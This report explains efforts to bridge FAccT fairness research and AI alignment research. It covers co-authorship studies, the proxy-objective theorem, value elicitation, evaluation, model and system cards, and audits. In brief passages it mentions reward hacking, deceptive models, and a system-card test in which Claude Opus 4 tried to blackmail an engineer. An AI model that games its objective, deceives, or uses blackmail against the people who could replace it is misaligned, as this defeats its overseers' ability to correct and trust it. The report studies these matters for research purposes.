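# Efforts to bridge FAccT-style fairness research and AI alignment research

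## What are the two fields, and how far apart are they?

FAccT research, named after the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency where much of it appears, examines how algorithms and AI systems treat people and who answers for the results. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially highly capable ones, pursue the goals and values that people intend. Researchers in both fields worry about systems that do something other than what people want, and both want to hold AI companies to account. But the fields developed as separate communities that have often quarrelled in public, and some researchers now want to connect them.

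FAccT research belongs to the wider field of AI ethics, which deals with the harms that AI does to people and groups. Alignment research belongs to the wider field of AI safety, which also covers misuse, robustness and loss of control. Some authors want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI. Most attempts to measure the distance compare the two wider fields, so their figures describe FAccT and alignment research only approximately.

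### What each field studies

A FAccT researcher might ask whether a hiring algorithm scores women lower than equally qualified men, where the difference comes from, and what a rejected applicant can do about it. To find out, researchers compare a system's errors across groups, interview people affected by its decisions, and study the law that applies. They also carry out audits, in which insiders or outsiders examine an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. Much of this work is sociotechnical, meaning it treats the people, institutions and incentives around a technology as part of the system. On this view, better code may not be enough to fix a biased hiring tool, because part of the fault lies in the employer's past decisions.

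The main meeting for fairness research is the Association for Computing Machinery's annual Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), which coded past papers and surveyed the community, describes it as the central venue for such work. The other large conference is AIES, on AI, ethics and society, which met in Malmö in October 2026. Each year its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and philosophy.

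*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of alignment research, gives four objectives for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the work into forward alignment, which is the training itself, and backward alignment, which means gathering evidence about whether a system is aligned and governing it accordingly. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, so much alignment research goes into scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. Other researchers study models' internal workings or look for reward hacking, where a system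 scores well on its measurable goal without doing what its designers wanted.

The two fields also have different origins. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people and the danger that such machines would end humanity. Amodei and colleagues' *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned this worry into a list of technical problems, including reward hacking and scalable oversight. AI ethics, according to Roytburg and Miller, draws on critical theory, the social study of science and technology, and applied ethics. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for historical inequities that the system has encoded and spread.

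Alignment researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences, but much of their work appears as preprints, company reports or posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for the field. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the founders of a planned peer-reviewed journal argue that existing venues underserve foundational alignment research.

### The 2023 quarrel, and the meeting places since

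The best-known dispute began on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first reference was to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models from the 2021 FAccT conference. The paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained of "fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

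Safety is now an ordinary topic at FAccT. FAccT (2024) presented its 2025 conference as a "big tent" for research on "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". FAccT's 2026 call for papers includes "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", "Value alignment and human feedback", and AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it can fail. The call also excludes work that lacks "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems" or is "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". The call for June 2027 repeats these topics and the exclusion.

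The second half of that exclusion is narrower than it may seem. The call welcomes "critical and sociotechnical foresight studies", so a paper is not excluded just for being about the future, and a test for deception in a model that people already use is hardly hypothetical. The requirement for social engagement probably excludes more alignment research, because a paper on a new training method or a model's internals can concern a real system without discussing the people around it.

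FAccT received 985 full submissions for its 2026 conference in Montréal, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 (FAccT, 2026). Evaluation was the primary focus of 115 accepted papers, followed by experiences and interactions (78), power and practice (40), system development and deployment (32), law and policy (30), and normative foundations (30). These categories describe the kind of work rather than its subject, so they don't show how many papers dealt with safety. Community members also organised 13 gatherings alongside the programme, including an AI safety social on 27 June. FAccT's listing describes a bilingual evening that would put the conference's sociotechnical work "in conversation with the broader AI safety community". One social event is slight evidence, but the wording implies that the two communities are still separate.

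The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, a steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell began the work in May 2024, and IASEAI became a nonprofit that November. It has held two conferences in Paris, in February 2025 and February 2026. The second drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. Both sides of the 2023 quarrel are involved. Margaret Mitchell sits on a committee of IASEAI's council, and the Future of Life Institute announced grants to the association of $1.85 million in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026. But Roytburg and Miller point out that calls for papers, including IASEAI's, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

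### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation through co-authorship. They gathered 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 across twelve publication venues: four machine-learning conferences, five natural language processing venues, and three specialised conferences (FAccT, AIES and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning). They left out preprints, partly because these have not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice.

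Roytburg and Miller searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept every paper that matched at least one. On a test set of 225 papers, the safety list caught 91% of the safety papers but wrongly flagged 41% of the others, and the ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers but wrongly flagged 56% of the others. They therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from each title and abstract whether the paper's main contribution was in either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of 120 decisions checked, the model agreed with one human annotator on 109 and with the other on 113.

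The model only filtered papers, and the keywords determined each remaining paper's camp. Papers that matched only safety words counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics words counted as pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Some of the keywords fit poorly with how FAccT researchers would describe their own work. "Explainability" and "AI transparency" are safety words, although transparency is the T in FAccT and plain "transparency" is on the ethics list. A FAccT paper about explaining loan decisions to applicants could therefore count as pure safety.

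Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, using the keywords from all their papers together. Their network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 27.0% were pure safety, 22.0% pure ethics and 51.0% mixed. With over half the authors mixed, this is a strange basis for a finding of two closed camps. Some of the mixed authors surely do work across the divide, but others may have been labelled mixed because of a single stray keyword.

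The main result is that 83.1% of collaborations are between authors in the same camp. Among safety authors, 73.5% of links are to other safety authors, and among ethics authors, 68.2% are to other ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively in one field, but don't explain how they counted the mixed half of authors. The percentages fit together exactly if there are only two camps. For every 100 links between safety authors, there would be about 77 between ethics authors and 36 across the camps, and 177 out of 213 is 83.1%. The mixed authors can't have been left out, because there would then be no links across the camps. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper, since its keywords would count for both of them. Roytburg and Miller most likely assigned each mixed author to the nearer camp, in which case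 the 83.1% describes people who lean towards one field rather than specialists.

The figure is still high, since roughly half of links would fall within one camp if links ignored the camps. But part of the excess comes from the labelling, because two people who write a paper together both inherit its keywords and so tend to be put in the same camp. Roytburg and Miller tested for chance by shuffling the labels at random, which does not correct for this. In a second network, which links papers that share an author, 71.2% of links stay within a field, but only 46.5% do for safety papers.

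They also counted the steps between authors, where one step joins two people who have written a paper together. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field are connected, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random in the same network. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are farther from one another than from safety researchers. At least some of the apparent distance between the fields may therefore come from safety authors forming a denser network than ethics authors. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average within-field pair shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

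Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. For each pair of authors from different fields, they found the shortest chain of co-authors linking the two, then counted how many of these chains run through the best-connected authors. They compared the result with two artificial networks, one in which they shuffled the field labels but kept every link, and another in which they rewired the links at random but kept each author's number of co-authors.

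| Best-connected authors removed | Paths running through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top 1% | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| None | Top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | Top 5% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | Top 5% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

When the field labels are shuffled, there are no real fields left to bridge, yet the top 1% of authors still carry 52.9% of the paths. Dependence on a few people is therefore largely a feature of the whole network, in which some prolific authors connect most pairs of researchers whatever their subject. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that the paths drop to zero when 100 leading authors are removed. But the top 1% of 4,564 people is only about 46, so removing 100 eliminates those paths in the shuffled network too. Their claim that the real network decays much faster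 than the artificial ones also conflicts with the table, where the rewired network falls furthest. The abstract also attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table counts 5% of authors. The version for IASEAI's proceedings keeps that wording (Roytburg and Miller, 2026).

Co-authorship is only one kind of contact between fields. People in one field can also read, cite, borrow from and argue with work in the other, and Roytburg and Miller accept that they measured social and institutional separation rather than a lack of intellectual exchange. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have looked instead at how papers engage with the other field. People mostly write with colleagues from their own department or company, so a low number of joint papers could reflect either hostility or ordinary specialisation. A comparison with another pair of neighbouring fields would help separate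 these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

The choice of venues also affects the results. FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, about a fifth, while alignment research has no comparable conference of its own in the sample. The network leaves out alignment researchers who post only on the Alignment Forum and legal scholars who write alone for law reviews. These two groups may well be farther apart than any researchers Roytburg and Miller counted.

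## Are fairness and alignment the same problem?

Researchers can work on the same problem without writing papers together, so co-authorship can't show whether fairness and alignment share a subject. Some researchers think they do, and want the word "safety" to cover both. Others reach a similar view by looking at the institutions around AI, what happens when a system pursues an incomplete goal, or how everyday harms might build up into a catastrophe.

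### One field for all harms

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. Under this definition, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the same field as a study of how to keep control of a highly capable agent. They think many safety researchers would accept the definition if asked, but in practice treat the field as being about catastrophes caused by future systems.

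They argue that the narrower view, in which safety means only preventing future catastrophes, fits poorly with what safety researchers do. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability apply to many kinds of harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of properties of its training text. Under the narrower view, two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research.

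Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue on practical grounds that field boundaries affect which projects get money and which experts governments listen to. A narrow definition of AI safety shuts out people who understand present harms and lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They want both kinds of research to appear in the same venues and AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

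But a shared name doesn't settle priorities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that projects would compete on how much harm each could prevent, and they suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank higher. People would still disagree about how much harm each project could prevent. For example, suppose a project aims to prevent a disaster that would kill eight billion people. Someone who thinks it lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a million will expect it to save 8,000 lives, while someone who thinks it lowers the chance by one in a billion will expect it to save eight. Both could accept the broad definition and still fund different research.

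The definition covers only part of FAccT research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability proposals mainly seek justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Explaining a decision to a rejected applicant may also be valuable even if it doesn't reduce future harm. They allow a project to belong to several fields at once, but some of the work their definition leaves out concerns accountability and transparency, two of the three topics in FAccT's name.

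Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) provide some evidence in *AI Safety for Everyone* about what safety research already includes. They searched two databases, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of 2,783 candidate papers, most of them peer reviewed. Of the eight types of risk they found, the most common was noise and outliers, where a model fails on messy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system would accept correction.

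This makes peer-reviewed safety research appear to cover much more than existential risk. However, the review searched for forms of "safe", "robust" and "align", but not for fairness or bias, and "robust" is bound to bring in papers about noisy data. The review also omits most preprints and the Alignment Forum, and its search ended in November 2023. It is good evidence that many safety researchers study ordinary failures of existing systems, but weak evidence that they study fairness.

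### Institutions as part of the system

A model that does exactly what its owner wants can still do harm if the owner wants the wrong thing. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, argue that the prevailing technical agenda is inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. They observe that companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. According to *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from the research institute Data & Society, their argument is also about holding AI companies accountable and considering the values of more of the people affected.

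Some work on catastrophic risk supports part of this. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on cooperation and deterrence, lists several routes to disaster, including misuse and a gradual takeover by aligned AI. It argues that even if developers solved alignment and applied the solution to every leading system, they would remove only the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) turns the general argument into 15 projects. Seven are about governance, five about understanding AI systems, and three about AI's effects on society. The agenda has 14 authors, including Kirk-Giannini, and grew mostly out of discussions at a 2023 workshop held by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

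Several of the projects would serve both fields. Interpretability tools could reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic such as race, or that it has an internal goal that would be dangerous in a more capable model. Whistleblower protections could cover staff who report algorithmic bias or a deceptive system, even if what they report is not yet illegal. Another project would set up monitoring in advance so that investigators can reconstruct an AI accident, including the decisions and workplace culture behind it.

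The agenda is less bold about institutions than its premise suggests. Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that involved no new research, such as creating public institutions and changing corporate structures. They also say that their backgrounds don't represent the full range of social concerns and that future work needs experts in social justice, legal theory and international governance.

An alignment researcher could accept all 15 projects and still object that institutions can't enforce standards that nobody knows how to meet. A law against deceptive models would achieve little if developers couldn't train an honest model or detect a dishonest one. A similar difficulty came up at a November 2023 workshop at Stanford for safety researchers and researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. One speaker, Shalaleh Rismani, recommended a method from safety engineering for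 finding hazards. Analysts start with the harms and losses they want to prevent, map how people and machines control the system, and then look for unsafe control actions that could cause those losses. But the method assumes that people already have some control over the system and know which losses they want to avoid, as Valenzuela and Harding (2024) note in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. Many alignment researchers fear losing that control. Lazar and Nelson's argument therefore shows that technical work isn't enough, but it doesn't reduce the technical problem.

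### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Another argument for convergence comes from alignment theory. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that pursues a proxy objective, a measurable substitute for what people want. In the model, people care about several features of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the system eventually has to take from the omitted features to improve the ones it measures.

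One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard, so the designers have the system optimize only revenue and engagement quality. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

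A simpler example, invented here, replaces the features with people. Three groups share 9 units of a resource, and each group's benefit is the square root of its share. The proxy counts only groups A and B.

| Shares of A, B and C | Proxy (benefit to A and B) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The system keeps improving by its own measure, while the total falls and group C loses everything. The damage stops there because a share can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, roughly, that when an omitted feature can fall much further, optimisation can push people's overall utility below any given level.

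The theorem has several conditions. People's utility must rise continuously with every feature, while limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system must keep increasing its proxy until the proxy reaches its maximum, or without limit if there is no maximum. For any level of utility, the set of achievable states that are at least that good must be closed and bounded, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help produce this condition. Finally, at least one feature the proxy omits must be able to fall low enough.

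The last condition's effect is clear if the benefit from a share of *x* is instead 1 − 2<sup>−*x*</sup> and group C can go into debt. With shares of 3, 3 and 3, the proxy is 1.75 and the total is about 2.6. With shares of 9.5, 9.5 and −10, the proxy rises to almost 2, but the total falls to about −1,021. A deeper debt would lower the total further.

At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell read the theorem as an argument for including more people. If each feature stands for what a different person cares about, then a system whose objective leaves someone out eventually makes that person worse off than they were at the start, rather than just denying them a share of the gains. On this reading, a standard argument for worrying about misaligned AI also supports representing excluded groups, as FAccT researchers have long wanted.

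Members of the audience replied that real interests may not be independent, so the conclusion might not follow. Suppose that group C can also use everything group A receives, such as a clinic open to both, so that its benefit is the square root of the two shares combined. Moving from 3, 3, 3 to 4.5, 4.5, 0 now raises the total from 5.91 to 6.36, although group C still loses a little. Interests can also conflict more sharply than in the model, so this objection doesn't make exclusion safe. Someone has to study how the groups affect each other before applying the theorem. NeurIPS's reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) mostly liked the paper but questioned how well its results apply to current real-world settings.

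The theorem also gives little support to partial inclusion. Under its conditions, leaving out a single feature is enough for disaster, so a proxy that covers 99 groups out of 100 eventually fails, as does one that covers only two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell instead propose two other remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the proxy omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list. The other is to let people revise the proxy regularly as conditions change, which works only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. These remedies support continuing oversight rather than a single consultation before training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper for a different lesson, that developers could limit how hard a system optimises.

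A complete objective fixes the error in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but it can still produce an outcome that many FAccT researchers would call unfair. Suppose the objective counts all three groups, but group C gets only half as much benefit from any given share, perhaps because the designers built the service for other people. The total benefit is then largest when A and B get 4 units each and C gets 1. The system has done exactly what its designers asked, yet the group that the service suits least also receives the least. Even with a complete objective, people still have to decide how to weigh one group against another.

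### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the line between present harm and existential risk. She gives a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as an example of how people commonly draw it. In 2023, after leaving Google to speak about AI's dangers, Hinton distinguished his concerns from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". People usually think of an existential catastrophe as one decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh describes an alternative in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

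The mechanism, taken from the study of complex systems, is that a disturbance in one place spreads through connected systems and grows through feedback. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has made public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, with each problem making the others harder to handle.

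Existential risk researchers have discussed the idea as related work in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the dangers of incremental AI development. But the 2040 scenario shows only that such a collapse is conceivable, not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and doesn't say how much damage would be too much. Without a threshold, it is hard to distinguish harms that bring collapse closer from harms that society can absorb. Societies also recover from damage, and the best protection against a chain of failures might be stronger power grids and banks rather than less biased models.

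Relying too heavily on the argument could also weaken the case for fairness. A lender that wrongly turns down Black applicants does them an injustice whether or not it makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. The engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a more modest connection. As Data & Society summarises it, a society that can't prevent algorithmic discrimination today is badly prepared to trace and control larger failures. Her argument doesn't depend on a threshold, but it does assume that the same skills and institutions would help with both.

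### Whose values should a model follow?

Both fields face the problem of value elicitation. Whenever developers train a model on human judgements, somebody has to decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them. Two early attempts to involve more people featured at the 2023 Stanford workshop.

Google DeepMind's STELA project used in-person focus groups. Researchers chose sample outputs from a model, asked participants to discuss them, turned the discussions into rules, and had experts review the result. The participants came from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans, and Latinas and Latinos. According to Valenzuela and Harding, the resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. But DeepMind's researchers chose the groups and wrote the final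 rules, and some of the workshop audience doubted that a leading AI company could give such a process democratic legitimacy.

Collective Constitutional AI, a project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, worked on a larger scale. In ordinary constitutional AI, a language model ranks possible answers according to a written list of principles, and developers use the rankings for training. Here, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed their own, and the researchers kept those with enough agreement. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on Anthropic's. The two models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's list showed slightly less bias on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes.

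The result suggests that public input need not make a model less capable, but it is weak evidence that participation makes models fairer, because the difference in bias was small and came from one test. Requiring agreement can also discard principles that matter greatly to a minority, which would repeat the omission that Hadfield-Menell warned about. Curtis and colleagues point out that no formula for combining preferences can determine who should have a say. They also warn of "democracy washing" and want public deliberation to have real power over decisions about AI.

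More recent work has made the question harder. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable AI behaviour, published between 2022 and 2025 in a large archive of language-processing research. Annotators labelled what each paper was trying to align a model to do, and their most common label was "underspecified". Many papers also failed to define whose judgements should count, and few gave a theoretical reason for their choices. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some details in the full papers, but Dönmez and Falenska found similar gaps when they read a selection closely.

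Some researchers are changing what they ask people to judge. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, describes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which evaluators experience the later consequences of an interaction before giving feedback. Advice that sounds helpful but turns out badly should score lower this way than in an ordinary comparison of answers.

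FAccT 2026 included a session on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make models work for people whose values differ. *OII researchers head to FAccT 2026* (Bozkurt, Sepúlveda Coelho et al., 2026) describes a study of what people want from AI, which Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale presented at the session. Truthfulness was by far the most requested quality, but people meant very different things by it. Almost everyone could therefore vote for a rule requiring a model to be truthful without settling how the model should behave. Most people also did not want AI to be influential, and a developer who only asked them to choose between two answers might never learn this.

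## What do the fields share in evaluation, audits and documentation?

People who disagree about which AI harms matter most can still back the same policy. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law. The parties set aside a dispute they are unlikely to settle soon so that they can act on an urgent practical problem. Governments similarly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on the basis for those rights.

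Stix and Maas wanted researchers on near-term and long-term AI risks to cooperate in this way without merging into one community. They argue that policymakers listen more to a united group. As evidence, they point to the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. They give only three historical cases, which can't show that unity determined the outcomes.

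People who disagree about AI's risks can still agree on audits and disclosure. Someone worried about biased hiring and someone worried about deceptive models both need test results and records that companies keep to themselves, so a rule requiring companies to disclose them helps both. But Stix and Maas warn that people may agree only on something vague, such as a duty to develop AI responsibly. They want agreements on concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests. The original disagreement can return when someone has to choose those tests.

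### What the tests cover

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation examines what a model and its technical parts do. Human-interaction evaluation examines how people use the system and how it affects them. Systemic evaluation examines effects on society, the economy and the environment. They borrowed the idea from safety engineers, who have long held that a component can work as intended and still contribute to an accident.

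They use misinformation as an example at each layer, and false medical advice can be evaluated in much the same way. A capability test asks the model medical questions, perhaps in several languages, and counts the wrong answers. A wrong answer only does harm if someone acts on it, so a human-interaction test gives people the model and records what they believe and do. A systemic test examines the effects once millions of people use the model, such as whether patients stop seeing doctors and whether health services can still correct false claims.

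Results at one layer can be a poor guide to results at the next. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. On their own, the three language models in the study identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. People may do better with newer models, but a higher exam score for the model alone wouldn't show that.

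Other harms are too rare to detect in an experiment. Suppose a model's advice leads one user in 10,000 to put off urgent treatment. There is about a 90% chance that a trial with 1,000 people would include no such case, but there would be about 1,000 cases among 10 million users.

Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety tests for generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Most were capability tests, and 75% covered text. Only four covered audio, and none video. Even the largest categories had gaps. Of 83 tests of how models represent different groups of people, 60 covered only text and 17% dealt with gender and occupation, while traits such as disability, religion and social class were missing.

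Experiments like Bean and colleagues' have since become more common, which fills part of this gap, but companies have not widened their own testing to match. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports from developers with 183 evaluations done after release. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly, but they couldn't find out what only developers know, such as where the training data came from.

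Alignment evaluators have also begun to look beyond the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has studied how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, this is close to a systemic evaluation of a single company, but it covers the pace of AI development and not harms such as bad medical advice to patients.

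### From model cards to system cards

Companies now publish much of their alignment evidence in documents that derive from a proposal by fairness researchers. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), a paper at the conference now called FAccT, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model. It would state the model's intended uses, describe its data, and give separate test results for different groups. Their sample card for a smile detector showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than other people, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden.

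OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 and another for GPT-4 in 2023. The change from "model card" to "system card" reflects a wider scope, since these documents also cover the filters and other safeguards around a model. They have also become longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) is about 120 pages and includes tests for reward hacking and for help with biological weapons, as well as a scenario in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer.

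Companies still publish tests and known limits at release, but they have mostly stopped breaking results down by group for each intended use. Instead, they often report only a score on a general test of stereotypes such as BBQ. Testing each use is harder for a chatbot, which people use for thousands of things, than for a smile detector, which has one use. But Weidinger and colleagues suggest that developers of general-purpose systems pick some high-risk uses and test those. For example, a company could report how accurate its chatbot's medical answers are in each major language.

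Companies also disclose less about how they build models. OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and dataset construction from its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, although the index had changed some of its criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. Researchers in both fields would want the information on training data, use and effects, and alignment researchers would also want the information on computing power.

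More disclosure may not make people safer. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call model-focused auditing and documentation "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They discuss an American healthcare algorithm that used past costs as a proxy for how ill patients were. Black patients had lower costs for equivalent conditions because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed this problem. A model card could have reported accurate cost predictions for every group without revealing it.

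The criticism is fair for documents that nobody acts on, but too strong for audits. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested three companies' face-analysis products, which Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly tested for bias. All three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Public testing had clearly changed the products, though the study did not measure whether they then did less harm in use.

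### What auditors need

Andrew Smart, one of the critics in *Unsafe at any AUC*, had earlier helped design a process for companies to audit their systems before release, described in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020). The auditors decide the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, run tests, and then judge the risks against the company's stated principles. Internal auditors can see far more than outsiders and can raise problems before anyone is hurt. But they work for the company they are judging, and the public may never see what they find.

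Outside auditors can have similar conflicts of interest. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied audits in fields such as finance and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable. Much depends on who selects and pays the auditors, what access they get, and who has to act on the findings. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, shows why. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

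The most influential FAccT paper on auditors' access to AI systems came largely from alignment researchers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors will miss too much if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the model's internals, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make it fail, or retrain it slightly to see whether it has a hidden ability. Training data, internal test results and deployment records help them work out where to look. The paper also calls for auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems means little if they had almost no access.

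Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose theorem on incomplete objectives appears earlier in this report, helped write the paper, as did Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark's institute issued the pause letter, and FAccT published the paper about a year after the quarrel over that letter. Apollo Research now cites the paper in arguing that testing only the finished model is not enough.

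People find many flaws in AI systems without a formal audit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting these flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. Users could report both racist output and ways around a model's safeguards through this system. The paper's authors include Alondra Nelson, who had co-written a case with Seth Lazar for a sociotechnical approach to AI safety, and Markus Anderljung, who studies the governance of advanced AI.

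Alignment research itself could use more outside checking. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, and the measure is demanding because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself. A fairer test would check how many of the claims had been independently replicated a few years later.

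### Evaluators inside the companies

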